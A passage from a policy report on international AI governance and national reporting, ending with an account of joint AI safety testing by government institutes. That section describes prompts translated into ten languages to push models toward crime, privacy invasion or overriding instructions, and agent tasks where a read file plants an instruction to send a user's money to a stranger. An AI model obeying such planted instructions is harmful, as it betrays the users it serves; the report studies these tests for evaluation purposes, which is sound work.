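Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI policy. The Panel presents its annual report there. The Panel has also offered to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and to accept new tasks from member states, so governments could ask it to work on national reports.

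The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists 163 national delegations among more than 3,000 participants.

The Geneva meeting created no duty to report. Its two co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, which is the only outcome document the resolution provides for. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas. Two of these were that countries need the capacity to use AI well as well as access to it, and that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can govern AI.

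Written submissions before the meeting, more than 1,500 over six months, showed less agreement on what should come first. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building highest, while most other groups put safety first. A reporting scheme would face the same division. Many ministries would probably prefer a form that helped them ask for computers and training, whereas researchers and campaigners would want one that revealed dangerous systems and weak enforcement.

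The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must first consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's work to guide these consultations. A government that wanted national reports could propose them there.

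The meeting would be a poor place to examine the national reports. If all 163 delegations had presented one in Geneva, and two eight-hour days had been spent on nothing else, each would have had just under six minutes. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants noted that the Panel has a three-year remit but the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session.

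### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The 2026 edition is the second full one. Independent experts write the report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. It focuses on general-purpose AI and its risks. The UN Panel covers a wider range of subjects, including AI's effects on jobs, culture and the environment.

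A government-nominated adviser might point out that the writers had missed an important test by a national institute. But the writers control the text and rely on published literature, and a government that nominates an adviser has no duty to supply data or assess its own policies. The simplest way for an institute to get its results into the report is to publish good research.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel are less independent of each other than their separate mandates suggest. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report for one of its main conclusions, that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw growing agreement about AI risks across international meetings and attributed it partly to these two reports. That agreement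 is useful to diplomats, but it is weaker scientific evidence than if two separate groups had reached the same result from different sources.

National reports could give the two groups some new evidence. The reports would add less if both groups interpreted them the same way, so it would help if governments published the underlying results for other researchers to examine.

### The Network of testing bodies

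At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments endorsed a plan to connect the new AI safety institutes. The resulting Network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they replaced "Safety Institutes" in the name with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026.

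The Network is a technical forum. Its members run joint tests and write guidance, which is the sort of work a reporting scheme would depend on, but they do not submit assessments of their countries to the Network. It also has no separate staff of experts who could judge such assessments impartially, so members would have to review one another's reports. This peer review could be useful, but members would have reasons to soften their criticism.

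Its membership is also small. Even if the EU's seat counts for all 27 member states, the Network represents 35 of the UN's 193 members. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. China and India are not members either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the Network among international venues it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The Panel wants governments, developers and scientists to have a more permanent place to talk, and considers a UN platform a promising option.

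The Network's small membership makes technical work easier, because ten testing bodies can compare grading software in a way that 193 diplomats can't. The Network could therefore develop methods for a reporting scheme while another body received the reports, provided that non-member countries had some say in which languages and uses the tests covered.

### The OECD and the World AI Cooperation Organization

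The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, already collects information on national AI policy. Its online policy navigator covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. For example, a national contact point (an official chosen by a government for the task) added the entry on the UN Panel, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 13 May 2026. An OECD analyst updated it four days later. The entry describes the Panel's purpose but does not evaluate its work.

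A database built this way can show which policies governments say they have. To find out whether a policy works, OECD staff would have to ask for evidence and be willing to publish unfavourable findings. The OECD has experience of this in fields such as economic and environmental policy, where officials from member countries review one another. None of the other AI bodies here has comparable experience of examining states. But neither China nor India is an OECD member, and many developing countries would hesitate to let a group of richer countries grade them.

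China is promoting a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries later that year. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. In August they still described it as "proposed", with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. States often have to ratify such an agreement before it takes effect, so it is too early to count the 29 signatories as members of a working organisation.

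Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Such a platform would suit training programmes and shared technology better than reviews of a government's laws. Its members could eventually use it to exchange test results, but the public plans include no panel to assess the results.

In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations around the world to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarks. If these organisations and the Network developed separate methods, a global panel could receive two sets of national reports that measured the same ability differently. Running some tests under both methods early on would take less work than reconciling years of results afterwards.

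### How climate reporting divides the work

Supporters of the UN Panel often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does not receive national reports. The IPCC's authors assess published research, as the UN Panel's members do. The IPCC mostly depends on measurements and models that scientists produce elsewhere, although Fournier-Tombs, in the article for The Global Observatory, groups it with bodies for which the UN collects and analyses the data.

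A separate IPCC task force writes the methods that countries use to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions. In the simplest method, officials multiply the amount of an activity, such as burning coal, by a standard figure for the gas released per unit. Countries with better data can use more detailed methods. Governments send the resulting inventories to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, and teams of experts review them under the treaties' rules, without the IPCC's involvement.

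This division protects the scientists, because if the IPCC graded governments, they would have a much stronger reason to fight over who wrote its reports. Governments already have considerable influence because they nominate authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The UN Panel is freer because neither governments nor the UN approve its findings. Its co-chairs have tried to protect that freedom by declining to recommend policies, because they think recommendations would politicise its evidence. A public ranking of countries would probably be more divisive than a recommendation.

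AI already has a scientific panel and a small group of institutes that could write methods, but it has no equivalent of the climate treaty's secretariat and review teams. Such a review body would need a mandate from governments to receive reports, a common format and timetable, and staff who could ask questions and publish findings about named countries. Its work would also be harder than climate review, because emissions of different gases can be converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide, while no common unit covers a chatbot's medical errors, its usefulness to hackers and the strength of a privacy law.

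The General Assembly could set up such a body, or add a reporting role to the Panel's mandate, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, during the session that opens in September 2027. Resolution 79/325 already allows the Assembly to use that review to reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue. A separate review body would cost more than giving the work to the Panel and could add to the rivalry among UN agencies that Oweke describes. But if the Panel did the work, its 40 members would have to judge governments while also persuading them to trust the Panel's science.

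## What do governments already report about their own AI governance?

Governments have accepted several duties to report on how they govern AI, but these have so far produced little that an international panel could read. The Council of Europe's AI treaty would require regular national reports, but it isn't in force. EU member states had to report by August 2025 on the money and staff of their AI authorities, but neither the reports nor the number submitted appears to be public. UNESCO and the OECD collect more material, mainly to help governments plan. Outside researchers have started to score countries using public documents.

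| Arrangement | What governments report | How often | Who reads it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI treaty, Article 24 | What they have done to apply the treaty | Within two years of joining, then periodically | The other parties | Non-binding recommendations |
| EU AI Act, Article 70(6) | Money and staff of their AI authorities, and whether these are adequate | Every two years from August 2025 | European Commission, then a board of member states | Possible recommendations |
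| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Banned uses of AI that occurred, and measures taken | Every year | European Commission | Evidence for the Commission |
| UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation | Action taken on the Recommendation | When UNESCO's General Conference decides | UNESCO and its members | Advice |
| UNESCO's readiness assessment | Laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure | When a government volunteers | The government, UNESCO and the public | Advice to that government |
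| OECD policy database | Descriptions of policies | When officials update an entry | The public | Nothing formal |

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature. Every country that joins must report within two years on how it is applying the treaty, and "periodically" after that (Council of Europe, 2024). The report must cover AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf, and how the government handles risks from AI in the rest of the private sector.

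The treaty requires governments to let people complain when an AI system violates their rights, and to have measures for assessing risks throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, governments must require tests before first use and after significant changes. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. A full report on these duties could explain how someone who lost benefits because of an algorithm can contest the decision, and how many people have done so successfully. But Article 24 requires only "details of the activities undertaken", so a ministry could describe the complaints procedure without saying how many complaints succeeded.

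Reports under the Council of Europe's AI treaty would be hard to compare, because each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Norway could therefore report on the treaty chapter by chapter, while Ukraine would describe measures it had chosen itself.

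Much of what an AI safety institute does could fall outside the report. The treaty excludes national defence, doesn't oblige governments to apply it to AI that protects national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. An institute that tested whether an unreleased model could help with cyberattacks might have nothing to contribute. A separate article requires governments to share information about risks that emerge in research, "as appropriate", so the finding could still reach other countries.

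Other governments would be the first to read the reports. Their representatives form a Conference of the Parties, which decides on the reports' format and can make recommendations. The Council of Europe (2024) describes these recommendations as non-binding in its explanatory report on the treaty, but says governments should take them into account in good faith. The treaty doesn't provide for experts to check the reports or set a penalty for a late or empty one. The Conference can hold public hearings and propose ways to bring in outside expertise, so it could probably add an expert review without amending the treaty.

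The Conference must first adopt its own rules by consensus, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The explanatory report defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, so a single government that kept objecting could weaken the reporting procedure before anyone had submitted a report.

The treaty also requires each country to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and has enough expertise, money and power to do so. The explanatory report allows this body to sit inside a government department that supervises AI, if it is sufficiently separate from the people it oversees. The treaty does not oblige a government to show its report to that body before sending it. If the Conference required the body's comments as an annex, readers would get a second opinion from someone with access to the same files, with little extra work.

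None of this has begun, because the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further action on the AI treaty in November.

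The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more ratifications, including three from member states, all arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027 and the first reports would be due by April 2029. So even if governments moved unusually fast, a panel would have to wait more than two years for evidence from the treaty. None of the EU's 27 members is listed separately as a signatory, so the EU's first report might be a single document covering all of them.

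A committee of government representatives, known as CDNET, looks after the treaty until the Conference exists. CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies* explains that CDNET promotes ratification and continues work on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. At CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel described their efforts to speed up ratification. The agenda in the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) has five items on parts of HUDERIA and none on the format of national reports.

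The committee could start on the reporting format now. Voluntary reports already have a basis, because the treaty's drafters strongly encouraged governments that join to invite other signatories to share what they are doing. A few volunteers could test a questionnaire and find the confusing questions before answers became compulsory. HUDERIA could supply some of the content, such as how many public bodies had assessed a system before using it. But it assesses individual systems, so even many careful assessments would not show whether a country has anyone to act on them.

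### What EU countries report about their authorities

The EU's AI Act already requires governments to evaluate part of their own AI governance. Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Article 70(6) requires member states to report to the European Commission on these authorities' financial and human resources, "with an assessment of their adequacy". The first reports were due by 2 August 2025, and new ones are due every two years.

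This self-evaluation is narrow, since it covers only whether the authorities have enough money and people. But a government can count both, and a law on AI has little effect without them. The European Commission's *Article 70* (text as of 27 July 2026) also lists the expertise that an authority's permanent staff must have: AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and law. A useful report could give the number of filled posts for each area.

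The European Commission asked member states for little detail about resources. Its director-general for digital policy, Roberto Viola, wrote to them on 25 June 2025, less than six weeks before the deadline. The annex to his letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks detailed questions about which authorities each country has chosen, their legal powers and how they avoid conflicts of interest. Its only sentence on resources repeats the wording of the Act. The annex contains no table to fill in and no definition of "adequate".

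Without a common definition, even simple figures such as staff counts could mislead. If one country reports 40 staff and another reports 12, the first may have counted everyone at its telecoms regulator who might handle an AI case, while the second counted only full-time AI inspectors. The second country could be better prepared despite reporting fewer staff.

The Act also gives governments a reason not to be candid. Article 70 requires them to provide adequate resources, so a government that reported inadequate ones would be admitting to breaking the law. The authority itself may have the opposite incentive, because a finding that it needs more staff would help it argue for a bigger budget. It therefore matters a great deal whether the authority or its parent ministry writes the assessment, and the Act leaves that to each country.

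Many EU countries weren't ready to report whether their AI authorities had enough staff, since a government could hardly do so before designating an authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a week before the deadline, some member states had yet to designate their authorities formally. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's public list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A missing entry doesn't prove that a country had no authority, since a government might have chosen one without finishing the paperwork.

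In its letter, the Commission allowed for delays in naming authorities by asking governments without a finished law to describe the steps they had taken, the steps left and the expected date. It made no similar allowance for the report on resources. A government without a finished law might have sent a budget plan, an estimate or nothing. No count of the reports appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many governments did each.

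The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which may discuss them and make recommendations. The Commission describes the Board as representatives from every member state, with the EU AI Office as its secretariat. This is a mild form of peer review. The representatives know what running such an authority involves and could spot an implausible claim, but like the members of the Network, they have reasons to be lenient with one another.

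In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed parts of the AI Act, including a paragraph of Article 70 on advice to smaller companies, but it did not change the duty to report on resources. Member states must also review every year what skills and resources their authorities need. A government that follows the law should therefore have recent figures well before August 2027, and could publish them without waiting for the Commission to ask.

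Another duty in the Act comes closer to measuring results. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires market surveillance authorities to report every year on banned uses of AI that occurred and on the measures taken. The Act bans some kinds of social scoring, for example, which involve rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly because of the rating. If an authority found a city council doing this, it would have to tell the Commission about the case and what it had done to stop the council.

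The authorities have good means of detecting violations. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* lists powers to monitor systems remotely and to see developers' documentation, data and source code. But a report of zero cases could come from a country where everyone obeys the law or from one where nobody looked. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many inspections the authority carried out and how many staff it had to do them. The report on resources could supply part of the answer if the Commission published it alongside the report of cases.

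### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reaches far more countries than either European arrangement. Its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation isn't binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations. UNESCO's General Conference decides when and how they report.

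UNESCO also offers a more detailed exercise, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which it published in 2023. It is a long questionnaire in five parts, covering law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Local researchers typically gather the answers with UNESCO and national officials, and the result is a country report with recommendations. The exercise is part self-evaluation and part outside assessment, because the government volunteers for it and helps supply the evidence, but people outside the ministry do much of the work.

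Chile was the first country to complete the exercise. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO presented both as follow-up to its recommendations. Officials appear to have used the findings, which is a better result than many government questionnaires achieve. However, the policy and bill show only that the government responded. To learn whether Chileans were better protected, UNESCO would have to return later and look at complaints, inspections or the performance of systems that people use.

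A panel could learn more from these assessments than from a list of laws, because the questionnaire also covers topics like internet access and education. But countries complete it in different years. An assessment from 2023 predates most of the AI agents now in use, so if a panel compared it with another country's from 2026, some of the differences would only reflect how AI had changed in between.

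### The OECD's database, toolkit and index

The OECD's policy database records which policies governments say they have. A newer tool, the AI Policy Toolkit, helps governments map those policies, choose priorities and find examples from other countries. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 article on work with governments in Southeast Asia, describes the toolkit as a tool for peer learning, not for ranking countries. Officials at workshops in Bangkok wanted help deciding what to do first, coordinating ministries and finding gaps.

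Officials are probably more honest when their answers aren't used to rank countries. An official who admits in a workshop that two ministries think they supervise hospital chatbots may get useful advice from a country that has solved the problem. If that admission lowered their own country's position in a public table, the official would have a reason to keep quiet. An international panel would have to choose between using the answers for advice and using them for rankings, or at least collect the frank answers separately from the ones it publishes.

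The OECD has also created an OECD.AI Index, which assesses countries' progress in implementing its Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for trustworthy AI with advice for national policy. The Toolkit, by contrast, helps with planning. If officials come to believe that their entries in one OECD tool will affect their assessment in another, they could make those entries more flattering.

Under the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations that develop advanced AI can voluntarily report how they reduce risks, in a common format meant to make the answers comparable. Government AI institutes have no equivalent framework for reporting, in a common format, how they choose their tests or handle dangerous results. The OECD could adapt the Hiroshima framework for them fairly easily, because institutes and developers do some of the same work.

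### Scores from outside

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from outside, using information public by 31 August 2026. It rated each country's "governance readiness" on 22 indicators in six groups. The indicators covered laws, institutions, standards, evaluation, compliance, incident reporting, training and international cooperation.

The study found most countries fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but less so in technical safety, checking compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The share was similarly low for controls on how companies deploy AI and for the governance of data, supply chains and open-source models.

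This pattern is believable, because announcing an institute is much easier than running a system that collects reports of failures. It also fits the EU's experience, where a detailed law was in place long before many of the authorities meant to enforce it. But because the study relied on public evidence, a country that presents its work well online could be rated higher than it deserved.

A government could also score well without doing much in practice. For example, one of the study's criteria is releasing an AI safety benchmark. Sarovia, the invented country with the medical chatbot, could meet it with 50 questions that two students posted online and never updated. A researcher would correctly record that the benchmark exists, even if nobody at the clinics had heard of it and the chatbot would fail every question.

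Incident reporting has the same weakness. Sarovia's ministry could put a form on its website and name an office by decree to handle the reports, but assign nobody to read them. The arrangement might even look stable, because the form would stay online year after year. A nurse who reported that the chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose would never get an answer. An outside researcher could discover this by submitting a test report or interviewing nurses, but doing either in each of 24 countries would take much longer than searching the web.

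Outside evaluators have interests too. The study's writing group came from the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, and from Chinese institutions including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The experts and contributors included people from the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, from European universities and from the British Standards Institution. These ties don't make the scores wrong, and the broad list of contributors may have corrected some errors. But a government that received a low score could ask whether people from companies it regulates had influenced the criteria, just as outsiders would ask whether a government's interests had influenced its own report.

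The researchers caution readers not to treat the results as a ranking or as a judgment on any country's capacity. This is sensible, but newspapers and ministers may rank the countries anyway. A panel that used such scores could discourage this by publishing the answer to each question with its evidence and leaving out the total.

Self-reports and outside scores are most useful when they cover the same thing. The nearest example is in the EU. A member state might report confidentially that its AI authority is adequately staffed, while the Commission's public list shows no contact point for that country. An outsider who could see both could ask the ministry to explain the discrepancy. Outsiders can currently see only the list, so they can find a missing authority but cannot check what the government wrote about it.

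### Counting what governments put in

The reporting duties and the outside scores mostly cover inputs, such as laws, staff, money and institutions, rather than results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found the same neglect of results in AI governance generally and described evaluation methods as underdeveloped. Even a ministry that wanted to report honestly on its results would therefore often have no agreed way to measure them.

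Ministries and reviewers both have reasons to favor inputs, such as laws, as measures. A ministry can list its laws in an afternoon, and a reviewer can check that they exist. Governments also control inputs directly, whereas the number of people AI harms also depends on companies, users and luck. A minister could reasonably object to a bad mark for a rise in AI fraud caused by criminals abroad.

A missing input can also be strong evidence. A country without an AI inspector isn't inspecting AI, however good its law. Having inspectors is weaker evidence, because even 50 of them may inspect nothing important. A panel could therefore use counts of staff and institutions to identify countries that lack the basics, but would need other evidence to judge the rest.

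The Council of Europe's AI treaty has twenty-one signatories, but only the EU has ratified it. An index that counted signatures as international cooperation would credit all twenty-one. Counting ratifications would be stricter, but even a country that had ratified the treaty might not yet have changed anything for a person trying to challenge an automated decision.

Outcome figures can also mislead. Suppose Sarovia's ministry hires someone to read incident reports, and the number of reports rises from 4 to 60 the next year. The chatbot may have become more dangerous, more clinics may have started using it, or nurses may have learned that reporting a problem gets a response. A simple count would make the ministry look worse just as its reporting system began to work, and a minister who wanted a low count might make the form harder to find.

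It would help to ask for several figures that can be interpreted together. For Sarovia, these could be the number of clinics using the chatbot, the number of incident reports, the share of those reports investigated, the supplier's typical time to fix a confirmed fault, and the chatbot's error rate when doctors retest it. If reports rise while the error rate falls, nurses are probably reporting more of the errors that occur. If both rise, patients may be in more danger.

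Some of this would fit into existing reporting duties. The Commission could ask for the number of inspections and filled posts alongside the adequacy assessments due in August 2027, and the Council of Europe's Conference could ask how many complaints people had made and won. Neither change would require a new treaty or an amendment to the AI Act. Both would require governments to keep records that many of them may not have, so they might be unable to answer several of the questions at first.

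## Can test results from different institutes be compared?

Institutes can get closely matching results on a simple automated test if they run the same fixed model and share their code and records. Three institutes did so in November 2024, but only after one had raised its score by more than six points. Results from tests in several languages and from tests of AI agents are much harder to compare, because someone has to judge the answers and the judges disagree. National measurement institutes solved a similar problem for physical quantities decades ago, and AI institutes could copy part of their system.

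### Three institutes test one model

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the Network's pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, the institutes chose public tests that were already too easy for leading models because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn anything new about the model. One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer, so a model loses marks if it makes one up.

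| Institute | Mathematics | Reading (F1 score) | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, at first 89.9% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each question and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight problems, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. Staff exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes.

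One was output parsing, which is how a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser that looks for a number at the end may mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes "so she has 42 apples left". The other was the limit on tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces. If the limit is too low, the model's reasoning can stop before it reaches an answer. Neither has anything to do with the model's mathematical ability. A panel that had received 89.9% in a national report could not have known this, and Singapore might not have known either without the other two scores.

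Agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt. The institutes searched for a fault because their scores differed. If all three had used the same bad parser, their scores would have matched and they would have had less reason to look. As a partial remedy, the participants discussed registering the design of a test before running it and agreeing in advance how to report failures.

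The reading scores differed because of the prompts, not a bug. The US institute spent extra time refining its instructions and got a score 9.4 points higher than the UK institute, which used basic ones. The scores were measured with F1, which gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave. For example, if the right answer is "Queen Elizabeth II" and the model writes "Elizabeth", everything it wrote is correct but it gave only a third of the answer, so it scores 50%.

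All three reading scores could be accurate, since each measures the model under a different prompt. The American figure is the relevant one for an official who wants to know what a skilled user could get out of the model. The British figure is probably closer to what a casual user would see. The institutes also reported how scores varied across several prompts, which is more useful to a panel than any single score.

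The US institute also gave the model a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the examples of reasoning with each question were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The participants concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The same questions in ten languages

In early 2025 the Network tested two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. According to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts were designed to make the models help with crimes, invade someone's privacy, infringe copyright or ignore their earlier instructions. Singapore's institute ran the models in every language. A third model then marked each response acceptable or unacceptable, and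 so did people who knew the language.

Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English. In French, the average gap was only about one percentage point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on some of the privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override their instructions. A panel that received one safety score per language would miss both differences.

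The judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The judge counted the warning in the response's favor, but the human annotator thought the response encouraged the user to go ahead.

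Results from Japan's institute show how much the choice between human and automatic marking matters. Human annotators rejected 81 of one model's 400 responses to prompts about crime, privacy and copyright. The automatic judge rejected 41 of those 81 and no others. The unsafe rate was therefore 20% with human marking and 10% with automatic marking. For the other model, the annotators rejected 30 responses and the judge rejected 11. If Japan had reported human marks and a neighbour had reported automatic ones, the same model's unsafe rate would have been roughly two to three times as high in Japan.

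An institute would have to measure the judge's errors separately for each language, and probably for each kind of harm. A panel could not correct for them by doubling every automatic figure, because the errors differ between languages. Kenyan annotators found that the judge sometimes rejected harmless responses in Kiswahili. It also counted more refusals than they did, whereas in Japanese it missed many refusals that people had recognised.

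Human marking is also inconsistent. French and English annotators disagreed about responses with nearly the same content, and Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so inconsistent marking was the smaller problem. But the annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced their marks. If it drew them towards the judge's decisions, their true disagreement with the judge was larger than the published figures.

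Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. In one about copying someone's handwriting, the Malay version replaced "forge" with the word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canada's annotators pointed out that a prompt about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Testing the same behaviour there would have required a different poem. Institutes therefore have to decide whether to use the same wording in every country or test the same behaviour, and a report should state which they chose.

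### Testing agents

The Network's next exercise tested agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results to July 2025. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information, and the other covered hacking.

For the part on fraud and leaks, members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Other requests were vague, and a careful agent would ask a question before acting. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that, depending on the language, one agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other passed 14% to 35%.

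These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or couldn't use the tools, so an incompetent agent could get a low safety score without doing anything dangerous. France's institute suggested also counting how often an agent completed a malicious task in full, which would help separate agents that attempt harm from agents that can carry it out.

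The sample was also small. The better agent's average pass rate was 46%, and with 156 tasks the 95% margin of error at that rate is about 8 percentage points either way. The institutes ran each combination of agent and language only once. Some of the differences between languages came from the translation of the tools. For example, translators might change a person's name in the task but not in the tool that had to find that person, and the agent would then fail because of the mismatch.

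Automatic judges did worse than in the exercise on conversations. One disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of tasks on average (15% to 36%, depending on the language) and the other on about 28% (23% to 41%), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In one case a judge detected that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

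Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the difficulty of judging agents may not fully explain the rise in disagreement. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet to reduce their influence on annotators, and more independent marking could itself increase disagreement. AI models have improved greatly since 2025 and today's judges may do better, but an institute would still need to check its judge against people before relying on it.

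The hacking part gives more reason for optimism. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia all started with the same tools, ten attempts at each task, the same token budget and the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the agents' instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the token budget barely raised it. Higher temperatures, however, reduced one model's success rate.

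The choice of test mattered far more. With the standard instructions, the two agents succeeded in roughly 57% and 68% of attempts on a set of tasks called Intercode, but in about 8% and 11% on the harder Cybench. Two countries could therefore publish very different "cyber scores" for the same model because they picked different tasks.

Prompts may still matter despite this result. The agents solved so little of Cybench that a worse prompt could hardly lower their scores, and the members tried only a few variations. Their statistical analysis measured the effects of settings, tests and models, but not the effect of which institute ran the test. The 2024 pilot, though small, is still the more direct evidence of how much institutes differ.

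On about half of the Intercode tasks, an agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single attempt was partly luck and repeating the test was important. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but another five reduced it little further. An institute with a limited budget might do better to add tasks than to run each one ten times.

Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of this. An institute that corrected the name would get a higher score for the same agent, and someone comparing the two institutes' reports might think the agent had improved.

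Even a published summary can be wrong. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures worsened the performance of the agent they call Model E and hardly affected Model F. The UK institute's summary swaps the two models. The mistake does little harm because both names are pseudonyms, but it is a good reason for a panel to collect the underlying results as well as the summaries.

### What the Network now advises

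The guidance that the Network completed in July 2026 lets evaluators vary their prompts but not their marking. By that standard, the pilot's parsing problem was a fault to correct. The differences between the reading prompts were legitimate, as long as the institutes explained them and nobody presented the three scores as measurements of the same thing.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may produce a prompt that suits only those questions. The Network's *Best Practice* therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. The evaluator tries out ideas on a handful, refines the prompt on perhaps 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

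This makes the score less biased but also less precise. The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so the 95% margin of error is a little over one point for a model that scores 95%. If an institute kept a quarter of the questions for the final score, the margin would double to more than two points, and the 1.6-point gap between the UK and US scores would fall within it. Institutes will need bigger tests if they want comparisons that are both unbiased and precise.

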